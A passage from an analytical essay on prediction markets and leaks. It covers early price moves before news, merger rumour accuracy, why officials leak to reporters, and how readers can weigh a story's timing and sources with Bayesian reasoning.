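Now suppose insiders learn of the event on day 20 and push the price from 16 cents back to 40 just before the news. The score is zero, the same as if the price had never moved, even though the leak more than doubled it.

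This may explain why so many scores are negative. Nechepurenko divided the 88 contracts into six groups by subject and period, and the median score was below zero in every group. Nechepurenko then subtracted the price expected from the passage of time alone. This raised the median from −0.21 to −0.02 for formal regulatory decisions since the 2024 election, and from −0.55 to −0.34 for military and corporate events in the same period.

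The correction is sensible in principle, but its derivation contains an error. The paper's first formula for the expected price doesn't account for the fact that the event hasn't happened yet. In the example, after 20 quiet days with ten remaining, the formula gives 11 cents instead of 16, so a contract with no leak would score about +0.08. The corrected medians are therefore only a rough guide.

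Comparing several deadlines for the same event is a better way to look for inside knowledge of a date. A week before the attack on Iran, a contract on a US strike by 28 February cost 20 cents, while one covering the rest of the year cost 75. Traders thought a strike was likely, but probably not that week. Someone who knew the date should have bought the first contract, pushing its price towards 75 cents while the second hardly moved. The passage of time alone would have widened the gap between the two prices.

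The first contract had fallen to 7 cents a day before the strike. It was back at 17 cents when Magamyman began to buy, 71 minutes before the news. Others had evidently started buying before then, but the price doesn't show whether they had inside information or had noticed public signs of an attack.

### How early do prices move?

Those prices come from *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026), which examines 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, including military strikes, ceasefires and diplomatic meetings. For each event, Fan and his co-authors looked for the first web report that met the contract's conditions, then checked whether the most heavily traded contract that paid out had cost at least 50 cents before that report. For comparison, they did the same for 51 central-bank interest-rate decisions.

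| Time before the first report | Geopolitical events priced at 50 cents or more | Central-bank decisions priced at 50 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| Seven days | 43% | 98% |
| One day | 56% | 100% |
| Six hours | 64% | – |
| One minute | 78% | – |

The central-bank figures show why an accurate early price isn't enough to infer a leak. Traders got nearly every decision right a week ahead, but central banks usually hint at what they will do, and the economic data are public. Inside information may have contributed in a few cases, but public information could explain the prices without it.

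Prices were least informative about the events that officials try hardest to hide. A day before the first report, the median price was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls, but only 32 cents for military strikes. Diplomats often announce that they are arranging a meeting, but armies have good reason to keep the date of an attack secret. If soldiers and officials regularly bet large sums on strikes a day ahead, the median price for strikes should have been higher. Those insiders may bet later, or bet too little to move the price, as Van Dyke allegedly did.

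The rise from 64% to 78% in the last six hours suggests leaks more strongly. However, Fan and colleagues say their dates are accurate to within hours, not minutes. If their search missed an early post by a local journalist, traders who had read it would appear to have bought before the news.

They also give a rough idea of how long prices lag behind reports. For the dated events, the median gap between the first report and the moment the price reached 95 cents and stayed high was two minutes. The market is probably less closely synchronised with the news than this suggests, because the study began with 256 events and dropped those whose dates were too uncertain or conflicted with the market, which could include some of the longest leads and lags. Lags can last for days. The contract on the rescue in Iran was still close to zero when it settled, six days after the raid.

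Football provides a cleaner test of how quickly prices react to news, because everyone watching sees the goal and knows what it means. The economists Karen Croxson and James Reade studied Betfair's prices after goals scored just before half-time. Play then stops for about 15 minutes but betting continues, so if prices were slow to react, they should keep drifting during the break. Croxson and Reade found that prices adjusted quickly and fully.

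These results suggest that prices react within minutes when traders are watching for an event and agree about what it means, but can take much longer to reflect information that nobody is watching for.

### A cure for cancer, published twice

On 28 November 1997, shares in EntreMed, a small biotechnology company in Maryland, rose 28% to $15.25. The journal Nature had just published a study of endostatin, one of two drugs the company was developing to cut off tumours' blood supply. The treatment had worked very well in mice. Newspapers, including the New York Times, also covered the finding.

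The excitement faded, and by Friday 1 May 1998 the shares were back at about $12, almost the same price as before the Nature study. That Sunday the New York Times ran a front-page article about the drugs. On Monday the shares opened at $85 and closed at $51.81. Huberman and Regev report in *Speculating on a Cure for Cancer* that trading volume was more than 400 times its normal level, and that other biotechnology shares also rose.

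The Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs* reported that the company's chief financial officer, Nelson Campbell, thought the article had made more people aware of existing research. But CNNfn's *EntreMed stock skyrockets* (1998) attributed the rise to "news" that the company had found a cure for cancer in laboratory mice. It reported that EntreMed's market value had risen by $509 million.

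That figure implies the company had about 12.8 million shares. If it had the same number in November, the original publication added about $43 million to its value, and the front-page article added 12 times as much.

In a semi-strong efficient market, Friday's price should already have reflected the Nature study. Either Friday's price left out public information, or Monday's price was too high. The publicity may have added some value by helping the company raise money, but it is hard to see how that could be worth half a billion dollars in one day. Huberman and Regev found that the shares still closed above $30 in the weeks that followed, more than twice Friday's price, so the rise was not just a brief panic.

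Two people could have bought EntreMed shares that Friday for different reasons. One might have read Nature and thought the company was undervalued. The other might have worked at the newspaper and seen Sunday's front page. Both would have quadrupled their money by Monday's close, and their trades would look identical. The science was already public, so only the second buyer had a secret, which was what the newspaper planned to print.

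### When investors react to old news

EntreMed is one extreme case, chosen because its price rose so much. *All the News That's Fit to Reprint* (Tetlock, 2011) tests the idea more widely. It measures how stale each story about a company is by how closely it resembles the previous ten.

Share prices responded less to stale stories, as they should if most investors recognise old information. But the response was still partly a mistake, since a price that moved on the day of a stale story tended to move the other way during the following week. Individual investors traded more aggressively when the news was stale, and the reversals were larger in shares that individuals traded heavily.

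Textual similarity is an imperfect measure of old information. A story can repeat nearly every word of an earlier one but add a crucial fact, or it can describe an old discovery in new language. The later price reversals make Tetlock's interpretation more convincing, because a price that has responded correctly to a new fact would not be expected to reverse.

Investors across a whole market may make the same mistake. *Stale Economic News, Media and the Stock Market* (Birz, 2017) studies newspaper stories about unemployment that appear after the government has published the figures. These stale stories still predicted the next week's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and the effect reversed completely the week after.

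In other cases public news ends an insider's advantage. *Does Public Financial News Resolve Asymmetric Information?* (Tetlock, 2010) models a market in which some investors trade on information before it becomes public. When the news comes out, other investors have less reason to fear that the person on the other side of a trade knows more than they do, so they become more willing to trade. Tetlock found patterns in returns and trading volume that fit this model. The same archive of company news can therefore contain both stories that arrive after informed traders have finished and stories that set off a rush to buy on old facts.

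In a prediction market, such a rush can last only until the contract settles. Before then, an old report that suddenly attracts attention could raise the contract's price, as the New York Times article raised EntreMed's stock price. Someone who had found the report earlier and traded on it would appear to have known the news in advance.

### Traders copy traders, and reporters quote prices

Polymarket's ledger is public, so traders can learn from each other's trades as they would from news. Some high-volume traders and bots bought after the Orcas, a group of traders the Anti-Corruption Data Collective suspects of having inside information. These later purchases came in two bursts, around the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026.

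That order of events fits copying, but all of these traders may have reacted to the same public signs, with the Orcas reacting fastest. Copying seems an unreliable way to make money. The Orcas, whom the collective chose because they had won, earned an average return of 132%, while high-volume traders lost an average of 2% and bots lost 1%. Those averages aren't limited to copied bets, so they don't show how copying alone performed.

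Fan and colleagues tested more broadly whether watching other people's trades helps. They predicted whether a geopolitical event would happen within three days, first from current prices alone and then by adding the recent net buying of several groups, including new accounts and accounts skilled at timing. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions from prices alone scored 0.935. Adding the groups' trades lowered the score to 0.923. A few new accounts may well belong to insiders, but someone who copied all of them would mostly be following people without special knowledge.

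Traders who copy an insider's small purchase can turn it into a large price movement, even if they don't profit themselves. But a foreign army watching for such movements could be misled, because traders may copy a lucky gambler just as they would a soldier with inside information.

Journalists then report the price. In January 2026 the publisher Dow Jones announced that it would show Polymarket's odds in publications including the Wall Street Journal. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) examines whether price jumps attract such coverage. It compares 173.7 million trades from 2024 and 2025 with 6,990 articles that mention prediction markets. It counts a price move as a jump if the price changes at least five cents during a burst of heavy buying or selling.

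Articles on a market's subject were about 33% more likely to quote its odds in the days after its price jumped than in the same market's ordinary weeks. In 74% of cases, the first quotation came after the jump. The link between jumps and quotations was clear for sports, politics, finance and cryptocurrency, but not for technology.

The price jumps may not have caused the coverage. If a candidate drops out of an election, the price jumps and reporters write about the election, even if they never looked at the market. Ibrahim and Zaki reduced this problem by comparing each market with similar ones in the same week, but they acknowledge that a shared event could still explain the result.

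Reporters seem to care more about which market moved than about how far its price moved. In the study's statistical model, a market's earlier trading volume was almost four times as strongly associated with coverage as the size of the movement. This makes it difficult to get a headline cheaply by pushing up a price. In the most obscure fifth of markets, a five-cent rise typically came with about $5,200 of net buying, but the press quoted 0.55% of jumps within a week. In the most prominent fifth, the same rise came with about $57,000 of net buying, and the press quoted 6.9% of jumps. Dividing the net buying by the chance of coverage gives between $0.7 million and $1 million per quoted jump at every level of prominence. A manipulator could recover part of that by selling the contracts afterwards.

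Copied trades can lead to news coverage, which can lead to more trades. An insider buys, other traders copy the purchase, the price jumps, and a reporter writes that the chance of a strike has risen to 60%, which leads some readers to buy too. Only the insider needed secret information, but all the buying may come before anyone reports the strike itself. A researcher who dates the news from the strike will therefore count every purchase as part of the leak, while dating it from the article about the odds would exclude the readers' purchases but still include the copied trades.

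### What could have caused the run-up?

A leak may also have reached more people than the trading records suggest. Nechepurenko points out that the same high score could come from one person with classified information, a group acting together, or many people responding to a rumour in semi-private chats. A rumour that hundreds of people have read is closer to obscure public information than to a secret.

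A price rise before the news is weaker evidence of insider trading when such rises are also common without insiders. Suppose insiders trade before ten of every 100 events, and the price rises early in eight of those cases. Suppose it also rises early in 36 of the other 90, because traders have noticed public signs. An early rise is then twice as likely when insiders are trading, but only eight of the 44 early rises, or 18%, involve insiders.

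These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Investigators can get a better estimate in a particular case by looking for an earlier public source, such as a local newspaper, a flight tracker or a five-month-old article in Nature. If they find one that clearly pointed to the event, the run-up is weak evidence of inside trading, however profitable the trades were. If they find none, suspicion is more reasonable, but they may have missed an obscure report that the traders found.

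## Why does secret information reach journalists, and how often is it right?

Reporters rarely pay for secrets, and people who leak them risk losing their jobs or going to prison, so most leakers must want something other than money. Stephen Hess (2017) of the Brookings Institution sorts leaks by motive, using a classification he first published in 1984.

| Type of leak | What the leaker wants | Example |
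|---|---|---|
| Ego | To feel important | An assistant describes a quarrel between two superiors |
| Goodwill | A future favour from the reporter | An official passes on something heard in another department |
| Policy | To help or hurt a proposal | The Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War (1971) |
| Animus | To embarrass a rival | An aide reveals a colleague's expensive mistake |
| Trial balloon | To test reactions to a plan | Part of a budget appears in the press before the budget does |
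| Whistle-blower | To expose a wrong | The New York Times reports that the government is eavesdropping without warrants (2005) |

The examples from 1971 and 2005 are real, and the others are typical situations. Adweek's *Why Do Leakers Leak?* reprints Hess's definitions. Hess thinks that people who leak a plan as a trial balloon usually want it to fail, because it is easier to stir up opposition to a plan than support for it. A leaked plan can therefore be genuine and still never happen because of the leak.

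A leaker can also have more than one motive. Edward House, an adviser to President Woodrow Wilson, was losing influence by the Paris Peace Conference of 1919. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why government leakers leak* describes how he began leaking to American reporters to regain a role in the secret negotiations. Leaking probably served both his ego and his policies.

Hess considers ego the most common motive, though not for the biggest leaks. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013), a law professor's study of US government leaks, cites a Harvard survey from the mid-1980s in which 42% of the current and former senior officials who replied said they had leaked at least once. Their most common reasons were to correct false information, draw attention to an issue and build support, but few people would admit in a survey to leaking out of vanity.

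Hess's list leaves out profit, probably because he studied officials rather than investors. In *Rumor Has It*, a study of merger rumours in newspapers, Ahern and Sosyura mention theoretical models in which traders gain by leaking what they know. An insider who has bought a contract at 17 cents could tell a reporter, sell at 60 cents once the story appears, and keep the 43-cent profit even if the event is later cancelled. Schmidt, at the French business school HEC, found that takeover rumours came true more often when the target's large shareholders tended to hold shares for short periods. Investors who plan to sell soon have the most reason to want a true secret published.

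### Leaks, plants and "pleaks"

Pozen counts only about a dozen American prosecutions for leaking to the media between 1917, when Congress passed the Espionage Act, and 2013. Indictments followed fewer than three in 1,000 of the leaks of classified information that officials reported to the Justice Department or documented publicly. The usual explanation is that leakers are hard to catch and a trial might reveal more secrets. Pozen argues that governments also tolerate leaks because they find them useful.

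Pozen first distinguishes a leak, which nobody in authority has approved, from a plant, an anonymous disclosure approved by the president or close advisers. His example is a series of news stories in which unnamed officials described the CIA's secret drone strikes in Yemen and said the Yemeni government had agreed to them. If the White House planted this information, it could defend the strikes without officially admitting to them. An official admission might have embarrassed Yemen's leaders and made it harder for the US government to refuse requests for records.

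Plants work best when readers can't tell them from leaks, which is why Pozen writes that "plants need to be watered with leaks." Suppose newspapers print 100 anonymous disclosures, 40 of them plants and 60 leaks. If prosecutors frighten off 50 of the leakers, 40 of the remaining 50 disclosures are plants, and readers will treat anything from an unnamed official as a message from the White House.

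Pozen thinks most disclosures are neither clearly approved nor clearly forbidden, and he calls these "pleaks". An aide to the secretary of state may have general permission to talk to a reporter about a negotiation, but not to reveal the particular detail that ends up in print. Reporters told Pozen that they often can't find out how much authority a source has, and their readers know even less.

Sagar (2013), a political scientist who replied to Pozen in the same law review, thinks legal, technological and political constraints make the government less able to stop leaks than Pozen believes. Low prosecution rates can't settle this, since they are consistent with both explanations. Pozen's best evidence is a special prosecutor's investigation into who had revealed a CIA officer's identity, which ended in 2007 with the conviction of the vice president's chief of staff for perjury and obstruction.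 The case suggests both that investigators can find out a good deal when they try and why senior officials might prefer that they didn't. But it is only one case, and Sagar's constraints may well explain many of the others.

### What decides the day

A source may choose when to talk, but other people and rules also affect when the story appears. Under an embargo, a reporter sees a study or a set of statistics early and promises not to publish before a certain hour, so many outlets publish at once. The law also sets deadlines for disclosure. An American listed company, for example, generally has four business days to report a signed merger agreement to the SEC, so reporters have little time to break the news after the signing.

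Quiet periods bar officials from commenting, typically before a decision or an announcement, but reporters can still publish. An anonymous conversation may then be the only way for an official to correct what the public expects.

Before publishing, reporters usually ask the subject of a story for comment, which warns the subject and may produce more information. Pozen quotes David Sanger of the New York Times, whose sources told him that an Iranian nuclear site was too secret to discuss. Sanger replied that it wouldn't be secret in a few hours, once his newspaper had published. The subject can also announce the news first or ask for a delay.

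But competition pushes reporters to publish sooner, because one who waits for another source may lose the story to a rival. *Active Market, Fewer Secrets* (2026), a report by the public relations firm H/Advisors Abernathy, covers 678 mergers and acquisitions announced in 2025, each worth at least $1 billion and involving an American company. The deals that leaked did so 72 days before the announcement on average, up from 52 days a year earlier, but the timing varied widely. Of the 20 largest deals, 13 leaked, including five on the day of the announcement or the day before and one eight months ahead.

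### Did newspapers keep quiet about Venezuela?

Editors sometimes agree to hold a story. Semafor's *News organizations held off on reporting Venezuela raid* (2026), published on the day of Maduro's capture, reported that the New York Times and the Washington Post had learned of the operation shortly before it was due to begin. According to two unnamed people, both newspapers waited several hours because the administration warned that a story could endanger American troops. If this account is correct, some journalists had inside information on the evening Van Dyke allegedly made his largest purchases.

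Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, supported this account the next day. PBS quotes him as saying that several news organisations "had gotten leaks that this was coming and held it". He thanked them but didn't name them.

Joe Kahn, the executive editor of the Times, disputes this claim. *New York Times editor says his paper did not hold back* (Kennedy, 2026) quotes his reply to a reader, in which he wrote that the Times had no "verified details about the pending operation", had no story prepared, and hadn't withheld anything at the administration's request. A reporter could still have heard an unverified tip that evening. Kennedy added in mid-January that Semafor hadn't corrected its story and that, as far as he knew, the Post hadn't responded, so the claim about the Post is unconfirmed.

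The Times had published a good deal beforehand. TheWrap's *NY Times Didn’t Hold Maduro Capture Story at Trump Admin’s Request* reports that an article on 27 December described a possible plan for land operations by Delta Force, the unit that later captured Maduro. Eric Schmitt, a Times reporter, had also heard that the military was moving in aircraft used for jamming, surveillance and carrying special forces. Analysts told him that nobody sends such equipment without planning to use it. By Christmas he expected an operation soon, but he didn't know whether the weather would allow it or the president would approve it. Even so, the contract on Maduro's removal stayed below 13 cents for most of the following week.

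Other cases show more clearly that journalists sometimes know more than they publish. Kahn acknowledges that the Times has delayed stories or left out details that might directly threaten American troops. Semafor reports that the Times held its story on warrantless eavesdropping for months. It also reports that American outlets kept quiet while the 2024 prisoner exchange that freed the reporter Evan Gershkovich was under way.

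A less reliable example, though the most famous, is the popular story that in 1961 the Times suppressed what it knew about the coming Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Kennedy, who researched the episode as a graduate student, found that the paper had published what it knew and left out only what it couldn't verify. Columbia Journalism Review's *When to Publish News of War* (2026) also treats the story as a myth.

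### The Fed's quiet period, June 2022

In May 2022 the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, told investors that the Fed would probably raise interest rates by half a percentage point in June and again in July if the economy developed as expected. The Fed wasn't considering a rise of 0.75 points in June, according to S&P Global's *Another steep rate hike coming at next week's Fed meeting* (2022). On 4 June its officials entered their quiet period before the meeting of 14 and 15 June.

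On Friday 10 June the government published inflation figures for May that were worse than the Fed had expected. A survey also showed that consumers expected higher inflation. Powell had made his guidance conditional on the data, but neither he nor his colleagues could now say publicly whether the guidance still held.

The Wall Street Journal published its story on the afternoon of Monday 13 June. Timiraos (2022) wrote that the bad inflation reports were "likely to lead Federal Reserve officials to consider surprising markets" with a rise of 0.75 points that week. The opening paragraphs cited only the new data and what officials had said before 4 June, and didn't mention an anonymous source.

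Investors reacted at once. Bond yields rose steeply, according to Axios' *Inflation pushes Fed to consider biggest rate hike in 28 years* (2022), and Fortune (2022) reported that traders in interest-rate futures increased their bets on the larger rate rise. Economists at Goldman Sachs and Nomura changed their forecasts. Marianas Variety's *Fed expected to ramp up inflation fight with big rate hike* noted that other outlets soon published similar reports. Those outlets may have followed the first report.

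Many readers took the story as a message from the Fed. FXStreet's *Federal Reserve Interest Rate Decision Preview* (2022), for example, suggested that an official had briefed the newspaper anonymously. On Wednesday the Fed raised rates by 0.75 percentage points, after smaller rises in March and May (Calculated Risk, 2022).

The guess about a briefing is plausible. The Fed usually signals its moves well in advance to avoid disrupting markets, but its last signal went out of date during the quiet period, when it couldn't use its normal channels to send a new one. In Pozen's terms, a story from such a briefing would be a plant, or a pleak if one official acted without asking the others. The story may also have been partly a trial balloon, since the Fed could watch the market's reaction for two days before deciding.

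But a well-informed reporter could have reached the same conclusion from public facts. Newsquawk's *FOMC decision due Wednesday 15th June 2022* (2022) reports that Barclays and Jefferies had already switched their forecasts to 0.75 points before the weekend because of the new data. The same forecast moved prices much more when it came from Timiraos, so investors evidently thought he knew something the banks didn't.

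It is also hard to judge how accurate the story was. He wrote only that officials were likely to "consider" the larger rise, which would have been true even if they had considered it and chosen 0.5 points. By Wednesday, investors expected 0.75 points, so a smaller rise would have surprised them, and the story may have helped to cause the decision that seemed to confirm it.

### How often merger rumours come true

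Merger rumours are easier to check, because a company either receives a bid or doesn't. Kenneth Ahern and Denis Sosyura searched a newspaper archive for rumours published between 2000 and 2011 and traced each one to the first article that reported it. They found 501 rumours about 354 companies. The number that came true depends on how strictly "came true" is defined.

| Test | Rumours that passed |
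|---|---|
| A public bid within a year | 33.3% |
| A public bid within six months | 27.5% |
| A public bid within a month | 15.8% |
| A public bid within a year, from a bidder the article named | 15% |
| A public bid within a month, from a bidder the article named | 8.4% |

The main figure of one-third is a harsh measure of the reporters' accuracy. Ahern and Sosyura counted a rumour as false even if the two companies were negotiating and the talks collapsed in private. About half of the articles described their rumour as speculation and didn't claim that talks had begun. One-third is still roughly the right starting estimate for a reader who wants to know whether a merger will happen, since accurately reported talks can still fail.

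Takeover rumours came true more often when the article gave a price, listed possible bidders or said that talks were under way, and much more often when the target confirmed the report. They came true less often when the article used words such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "apparently". The odds of a bid were 1.65 times as high for companies without one of the world's most valuable brands as for companies with one, probably because newspapers will print weaker rumours about well-known companies.

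Rumours from anonymous sources were as accurate as those from named sources. Anonymity was also too common to help readers much in telling true rumours from false ones, since 92% of the rumours came from unnamed sources. Share prices still rose more when the source was anonymous.

Accuracy depended more on the reporter than on the newspaper. Older reporters were right more often, as were those who had studied journalism or specialised in the target's industry. Dennis Berman of the Wall Street Journal had the most scoops, and 15 of his 24 came true. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a reporter with a one-in-three chance of being right each time would do that well only about 0.3% of the time.

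Investors could only partly tell true rumours from false ones. On the day a rumour was published, the target's shares beat the market by 6.9% if a bid later came and by 3.0% if it didn't. The average was 4.3%. Over the next ten days the average target lost 1.4%, which suggests that investors had believed too many of the rumours.

A rough calculation supports this. Shareholders in a takeover target typically gain 15% to 20%, so a rumour with a one-in-three chance of being true should raise the price by about 5% to 7%. The shares rose about 3% in the 20 trading days before the article, and the reaction on the day brought the total gain to 7.3%. The total later fell to 5.9%, close to the middle of the expected range. The calculation ignores the months that shareholders may have to wait for a bid, and some of the gain before the article may have been unrelated to the rumour.

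More recent figures suggest that leaks have become more common. H/Advisors Abernathy found that 42% of the 678 large deals it studied leaked in 2025, up from 31% the year before, and that the first article named the right buyer in 67% of the leaked deals. The firm has an interest in the subject because it advises companies on how to prepare for leaks. A larger problem is that it counted only deals that companies went on to announce. The 42% is therefore the chance that an announced deal leaked, but a reader of a rumour needs the chance that a rumoured deal is real. If newspapers reported 570 deals that never happened in addition to the roughly 285 that leaked, a third of the deals they reported were real. If they reported only 30 that never happened, about 90% were real.

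Studies that start from the rumours find lower success rates. Andres, Bazhutov and colleagues (2023), in *Does Speculative News Hurt Productivity?*, cite several in which 70% to 90% of takeover rumours did not come true. One of those studies traced 70% of its rumours to opinion pieces or to speculation in the press, blogs and social media, so the lower success rate may partly reflect weaker sources than the newspaper articles in the older sample.

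Share prices also moved differently before the two kinds of rumour were published. For the roughly 10,000 rumours in Andres and colleagues' study that hadn't led to a bid within two years, share prices had beaten the market by only 0.1% over the two months before publication. In Ahern and Sosyura's newspaper sample, prices rose 3% before the article, and the rise was about as large for false rumours as for true ones. Ahern and Sosyura suggest that reporters may discover some rumours while trying to explain why a share has jumped. Such a jump could lead a reporter to the story whether the early buyers were insiders or had only heard the same false rumour.

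## What can a reader infer from why and when a story appears?

About a third of the merger rumours that Ahern and Sosyura traced led to a public bid within a year, so a reader who knows nothing else about a rumour can start from that rate. Most news has no such record. For example, nobody has counted how often a report about possible sanctions or air strikes is soon followed by the action itself. The reader has to estimate the chance indirectly, by comparing how likely the story would have been if officials had decided to act with how likely it would have been if they hadn't.

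A reader using Bayesian reasoning counts as evidence both the story's contents and the fact that this outlet printed it today, with these sources.

### From a story to a probability

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a government has secretly decided to impose sanctions on a foreign bank. A newspaper then reports that sanctions are likely. The reader estimates that such a story had a 30% chance of appearing today if the government has decided to impose them, and a 3% chance if it hasn't.

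Out of 1,000 situations like this one, the government has decided in 100, and 30 of those produce a story. It hasn't decided in the other 900, but 27 of those produce a story too. So the government has decided in 30 of the 57 situations that produce a story, or about 53%.

The likelihood ratio is 30% to 3%, or 10. Multiplying the original odds of 1 to 9 by 10 gives 10 to 9, which is again a probability of 53%. Only the ratio matters, so a story with probabilities of 3% and 0.3% would be much rarer but just as informative.

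If no story appears, the 10% falls only to about 7%. A week of silence would lower it to about 1% if each day brought an independent chance of a leak, but a government that kept its secret on Monday will probably keep it on Tuesday for the same reasons. When only a few dozen people know about a plan, as with a commando raid, a reader can infer almost nothing from silence.

Suppose a contract on sanctions already trades at 45 cents. The reader's estimate has risen by 43 percentage points to 53%, but the reader's edge is only the gap between that estimate and the price, about 8 cents. But if such stories appear 5% of the time when no decision has been made, instead of 3%, the right estimate is 40% and the contract is too expensive. Decisions can also be reversed or delayed past the contract's deadline. If that happens to one in five, the 53% falls to 42%, which is also below the price.

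Multiplying the odds at 45% by 10, which gives 89%, counts the story twice if the price rose to 45 cents because traders had read it. And if the reporter wrote the story because the price had jumped, the story may contain no information that wasn't already in the price.

### Who could have known, and who wanted it printed?

The two probabilities are guesses, and details of the story help to improve them.

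The number of sources behind a story matters less than whether they were in a position to know and whether they learned it separately. Newspapers seldom reveal either, and three people "familiar with the matter" may all have read the same memo. Anonymity is a poor guide to accuracy, since merger rumours from unnamed sources were as accurate as those from named ones.

Facts that only one side could have supplied are more useful. If an article gives the price that a bidder offered in a private letter, somebody who saw the letter has probably talked. People who are guessing about a takeover don't usually have such a figure, which may be one reason rumours with a price came true more often. The figure is good evidence of an offer, but weaker evidence that the deal will close. If every detail seems to come from the target company, its managers may be trying to attract a higher bid or stir up opposition.

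It therefore helps to ask who gains from publication. Suppose one faction in the government wants the sanctions and hopes that a story will force a decision. Its members have a reason to call reporters before any decision is made, so the chance of a story appearing when there is no decision might be 15% instead of 3%. The likelihood ratio would fall from 10 to 2, and the reader's estimate from 53% to 18%. A story that embarrasses the people who confirmed it deserves more weight, because they had less reason to help with a false one.

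### Narrow denials, old stories and missing statements

A press office that wants to deny a true story without lying will look for a part that is false. For example, "No order has been signed" is true if the order was spoken or will be signed tomorrow. In *How to Bounded Distrust*, a short guide to reading the news, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) advises readers to watch for oddly specific denials and for words that differ from an outlet's usual style, though he adds that lawyers can be the reason for both. When the editor of the New York Times wrote that his paper had no verified details of the coming raid on Venezuela, he left open whether anyone there had heard an unverified tip. But editors routinely distinguish verified facts from unverified ones, so he might have chosen the same words even if nobody had heard anything.

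Harold Graves, who organised the US government's wartime service for monitoring foreign radio, gave Congress a simpler example in 1944. A boy comes home from a fight, and when his parents ask who won, he says the other boy didn't fight fair. They know at once that he lost. The CIA's *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988), a memo on how analysts read foreign media, uses this story to show how much an inference depends on context. The parents can tell he lost because they know their son and what he would have said if he had won.

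In the same way, the absence of a statement is informative only if readers know how often such statements are usually made. Suppose the finance ministry denies 90% of false reports about sanctions within a day, but only 30% of true ones. A day without a denial is then 7 times as likely if the report is true (70%) as if it is false (10%), which raises the estimate from 53% to 89%. If the ministry never comments on sanctions, its silence leaves the estimate at 53%.

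A well-informed enemy can also choose to stay silent. Before an Allied landing in Italy during the Second World War, monitors listened to German broadcasts for any sign that the enemy expected it. Terrazas (2021), in *Propanal*, a US Army officer's thesis on the history of propaganda analysis, reports that they heard none and that resistance to the landing was light. Inferring from the silence that the Germans did not expect the landing turned out well, but the inference was weak because a German commander who had guessed the date would have wanted to keep it off the radio.

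When a newspaper returns to an old matter although nothing new has happened in public, the timing can be a clue. A regulator may be about to act, or a lawyer may have sent the reporter a file. Mowshowitz advises readers to "ask why" an article was written at all. The reason is often ordinary, such as an anniversary, the end of an embargo, or a reporter finishing a long project, and it makes sense to check for these before suspecting a secret. The front-page article that sent EntreMed's shares soaring described research that had appeared five months earlier, so the return of an old subject is weak evidence of a new development.

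### Ten reports from one source

If a second newspaper reports the sanctions from a separate source, and the same likelihood ratio of 10 applies, the two ratios multiply to 100 and the estimate rises from 53% to 92%. If the second newspaper only repeats the first, it would have done so whether or not the government had decided on them. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the estimate stays at 53%, even if eight more newspapers copy the story.

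Real cases often fall in between. A rival with some sources of its own might repeat the story 90% of the time if it is true and 80% if it is false, because a source occasionally warns the editors off a false one. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.125, which raises the estimate from 53% to 56%. It may even be a bad sign when a newspaper with good contacts in the ministry attributes the story to its competitor, because its own reporters have presumably tried and failed to confirm it.

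Copied claims can be hard to recognise. *How to Bounded Distrust* describes a loop in which Wikipedia cites a source, one outlet cites Wikipedia, a second outlet cites the first, and Wikipedia then replaces its original source with the second outlet. By then nobody remembers where the claim came from, and it appears to have several sources. One credible person who endorses a false claim can start such a cascade. Mowshowitz's example is the claim that more athletes had died in one year than in the previous 38.

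A claim looks more convincing when opponents agree on it, because neither has an obvious reason to copy the other. One reader of Mowshowitz's guide suggested that this rule fails when a small terrorist group and an authoritarian government both describe the group as powerful. The group wants to seem important, and the government wants a larger security budget. People who would say the group is weak may have no spokesman.

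### What an outlet won't say falsely

Clues in the wording are useful only if outlets follow some rules about what they print. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Bounded Distrust*, argues that even biased outlets do. Alexander, a liberal who distrusts Fox News, would still believe it if it reported a mass shooting at Yankee Stadium and showed live footage of people running. He would also believe its report that the police had arrested a suspect with a particular name, even if the suspect's origin suited Fox's politics. He thinks Fox may slant a story, but its managers would rather avoid the scandal that inventing an arrest would cause.

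His example from the other side is a Washington Post article about Abraham Lincoln's supposed admiration for Karl Marx. The article claimed it was "nearly guaranteed" that Lincoln regularly read Marx, because Lincoln read a newspaper that Marx wrote for. It mentioned that Marx had written to Lincoln, but not that presidents get thousands of letters or that nobody has shown Lincoln read the ones from Marx. Most of the statements were literally true, but a casual reader would end up believing something false.

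An article can be strong evidence for what it states but almost no evidence for what it implies. A reporter would rarely write that police had arrested a man if they hadn't. But a reporter who wanted readers to link Lincoln with Marx could have assembled much the same hints whether or not the two men had any connection.

Attribution matters most to people who bet on wars or official decisions. Under the rules in Mowshowitz's guide, a reporter may print almost any claim that the article attributes to somebody. A report that officials expect a strike this week is therefore good evidence that some officials said so, but not that they were right or honest. He also warns that headlines follow looser rules, because someone other than the reporter usually writes them, and that they may contradict the article.

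Mowshowitz is less trusting than Alexander. In *On Bounded Distrust* (2022), he gives four reasons for believing the stadium report: the claim is specific, anyone could quickly expose it if it were false, Fox has no habit of telling that kind of lie, and a mass shooting doesn't suit its politics. If there were no footage and the report came from an outlet that likes to report mass shootings, he would lower his confidence to about 95%. He believes the penalties for breaking the old rules have shrunk, especially since the pandemic. He also thinks an outlet may sacrifice its reputation for a single lie if the stakes are high enough, which he calls using its "One Time".

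The two men support their views with examples, not a count of false statements, so it is hard to say who is right about the trend. Alexander later defended his position against readers' proposed counterexamples in *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media Very Rarely Lying*, but estimating how often the media lie would require a random sample of articles. Their practical advice is similar, and both would believe the stadium report. The exception for high stakes still matters here, because somebody might think a lie was worth telling in a story that moves the price of a military contract.

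Some sources lie by a predictable amount. Alexander repeats an old joke that a "good" harvest in the Soviet Union meant famine, because officials would have called a decent one "glorious". Anyone who had followed the announcements for years could work out what they meant. During the Second World War, government analysts tried to do this systematically with German propaganda.

### How analysts read Goebbels

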